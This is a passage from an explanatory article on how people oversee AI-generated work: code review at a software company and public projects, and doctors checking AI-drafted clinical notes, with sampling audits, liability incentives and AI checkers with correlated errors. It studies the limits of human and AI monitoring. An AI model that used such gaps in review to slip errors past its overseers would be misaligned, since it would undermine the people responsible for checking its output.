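| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The company had used all three oversight options. It found more reviewers, spent less effort on many changes and left others to software.

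The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been the main protection against bad code, failures should have increased, so these results are evidence against the pessimistic reading. The AI reviewers may have caught enough of the errors, people may have been good at choosing what to skip, or much of the earlier review may have found few problems. In any of those cases, people with limited attention can oversee more output than the simple arithmetic implies.

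The measures are narrow, however. He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. The company had generous AI budgets and a lot of recent code, so other companies may do worse. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

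Careful review didn't get faster, either. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to reach a decision than other changes of similar size by the same developer. Among merged changes with written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge. The company kept pace by sending fewer changes through careful review.

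Public software projects show a similar limit on attention. Bodkin and colleagues examined code from 224 organizations and found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in spring 2026 than in early 2024. Human comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use and to 46% on the rest. Multiplying those figures suggests that each contributor's code received about as many comments as before, or up to 30% more, although there was nearly three times as much code. AI-written code may be wordier and need fewer comments per line, so the lower rate is only a rough sign that people are reviewing code less closely.

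### What a signature is worth

When a programmer approves code without comment, or a doctor signs a note without editing it, the reviewer may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may not have read it at all. Timing can sometimes show which happened. A doctor who opens and signs a 1,000-word note in 20 seconds hasn't read it. The signature still identifies who is responsible, but it gives the next doctor little reason to trust the text.

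Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions made more effort to verify them and showed less automation bias. But a doctor with no time between patients can't check notes carefully without running late, however accountable they feel. Bodkin and colleagues also discuss the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a situation where a person takes the blame for a system they can't understand or control. A doctor isn't quite in that position, because they can rewrite a draft or decline to use the scribe. An employer that schedules patients as if notes need no checking brings the doctor closer to it.

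The clinician who signs a note is responsible for it, but the employer controls the schedule and the vendor controls how often the software makes mistakes. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will spend too little on verification if they bear only part of the harm from failures.

Suppose four minutes of checking costs an employer $9 and removes a 1% chance of an error that would cause $2,000 of harm. The check prevents $20 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But if the employer would have to pay for only a quarter of the harm, the check saves it an average of $5, and it does better financially to use the time for more patients. Making the employer liable for more of the harm would change this calculation, but making the clinician liable for more would not. More liability for the vendor would give the vendor a reason to reduce errors.

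Regulation could also require that reviewers have the time or competence to check AI output, but a general duty of oversight may not be enough. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems can understand what those systems can and can't do but, as Bodkin and colleagues note, it doesn't clearly specify how much they need to understand. Even a hospital that trained its doctors thoroughly could give them only 30 seconds to check each draft.

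### Making limited review go further

When people can't check everything, they can check a random sample. The chance of finding at least one failure in n items is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the share of items that would fail. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of the work would fail, but that it takes 90 if only 5% would. If 1% of clinical notes contained a serious error, auditors would need to check 230 notes to have a 90% chance of finding one.

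Sampling is therefore good at revealing widespread problems, such as the missing diagnoses that coders found in Wisconsin, but it doesn't help a patient whose faulty note isn't in the sample. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which developers would answer questions about their own work without AI help. If they didn't understand the work, releases that depend on it would be paused. Nobody has tried this at a leading AI company, and developers might study for the audit instead of understanding the work when they approve it.

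Reviewers can also spend more time where a mistake would do more harm. With 60 items and two hours, they could give 12 risky items 6 minutes each and the other 48 one minute each. Yang and colleagues recommend adjusting both human and AI review to the complexity of a code change, which makes sense because their AI reviewers missed more bugs in large and mixed changes. But reviewers would have to judge an item's risk before reading it carefully. An AI draft for a patient with ankle pain might look routine and still contain a false instruction to start aspirin.

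AI can help with that sorting. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers reported using it to decide which changes deserved their attention. But if the AI wrongly marks a change as safe, a person may never see it.

Of these remedies, using a second AI as the checker has the strongest evidence, though some of it is discouraging. In Yang and colleagues' public test, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and the other half came to light later. The best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project.

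The test counted the known bugs found but didn't measure the time people would spend on false alarms. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. A tool that is good at finding bugs may therefore be of little help to a busy reviewer.

The evidence on how much AI systems share blind spots is more mixed than Catalini and colleagues' model implies. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites research in which two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors in AI judges from different companies. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16.1%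 in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks.

These findings can all be right. If two judges each independently got 10% of items wrong, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong. An overlap of 16% or 20% could therefore be well above chance and still leave most errors for the other judge to catch. A checker from a different model family seems the better choice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reviews by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%, compared with 52.2% for reviews by the same model, so a different model was more likely to find something new.

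Links to the source reduce the time each check takes. In *Level Up!*, one developer described checking an AI comment by going to the exact place in the code it referred to. Links from clinical notes to recordings work the same way, although there is no good evidence yet of how much they help. A recording can confirm only what somebody said, not whether it was true.

Shorter output would help reviewers most directly. At the Melbourne reading speed, a reviewer can read 28 notes of 1,000 words in two hours, or 71 notes of 400 words. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less likely to catch a bug in a larger change, and they cite earlier research that found the same of human reviewers. Yet at the company He and colleagues studied, the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 as output rose, so reviewers had more and longer changes to read.

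A strict word limit could do harm in medicine because the software might leave out more, and omissions are the errors doctors find hardest to notice. The limit would be safer for repeated text and normal results than for the patient's story or the plan. Programmers could meet a similar limit by splitting one change into several, which makes each easier to read but doesn't reduce the total amount to read.

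### The doctor was in the room

Clinical notes are unusually easy for humans to oversee because the person who checks the draft was at the visit. A doctor can compare "no chest pain" with their memory of what the patient said. A programmer reviewing AI-written code usually has no such memory and must work out what the code does. In *Level Up!*, 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, so their understanding of the code may come from the same kind of system that wrote it.

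Directing an AI doesn't create the same memory as doing the work. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers asked students to recall a line of code they had submitted. Of those who worked without AI, 85% remembered one accurately, compared with 48% of those who used it. When asked again later, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall any line. Doctors should do better with notes, since they need to remember a conversation they took part in rather than text that software wrote.

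The volume of AI output is also easier to control in a clinic. An AI scribe drafts one note per visit, and visits rose by only 1.7% in the five health systems, so the work of checking notes is more likely to grow because notes get longer than because there are more of them. AI agents that write code or run experiments have no such limit, and a person can start many of them at once.

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and they can often undo a bad change. Doctors can't repeat a visit exactly, and a false diagnosis can spread to other notes before anyone questions it. A low rate of reversed code changes is therefore weak evidence about the safety of lightly checked notes. Careful checking by doctors also wouldn't show that people can supervise AI work they didn't witness, because doctors are present at the visits being documented. The physicians who answered messages from patients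 they had never met were closer to that position, and they missed most of the planted errors.
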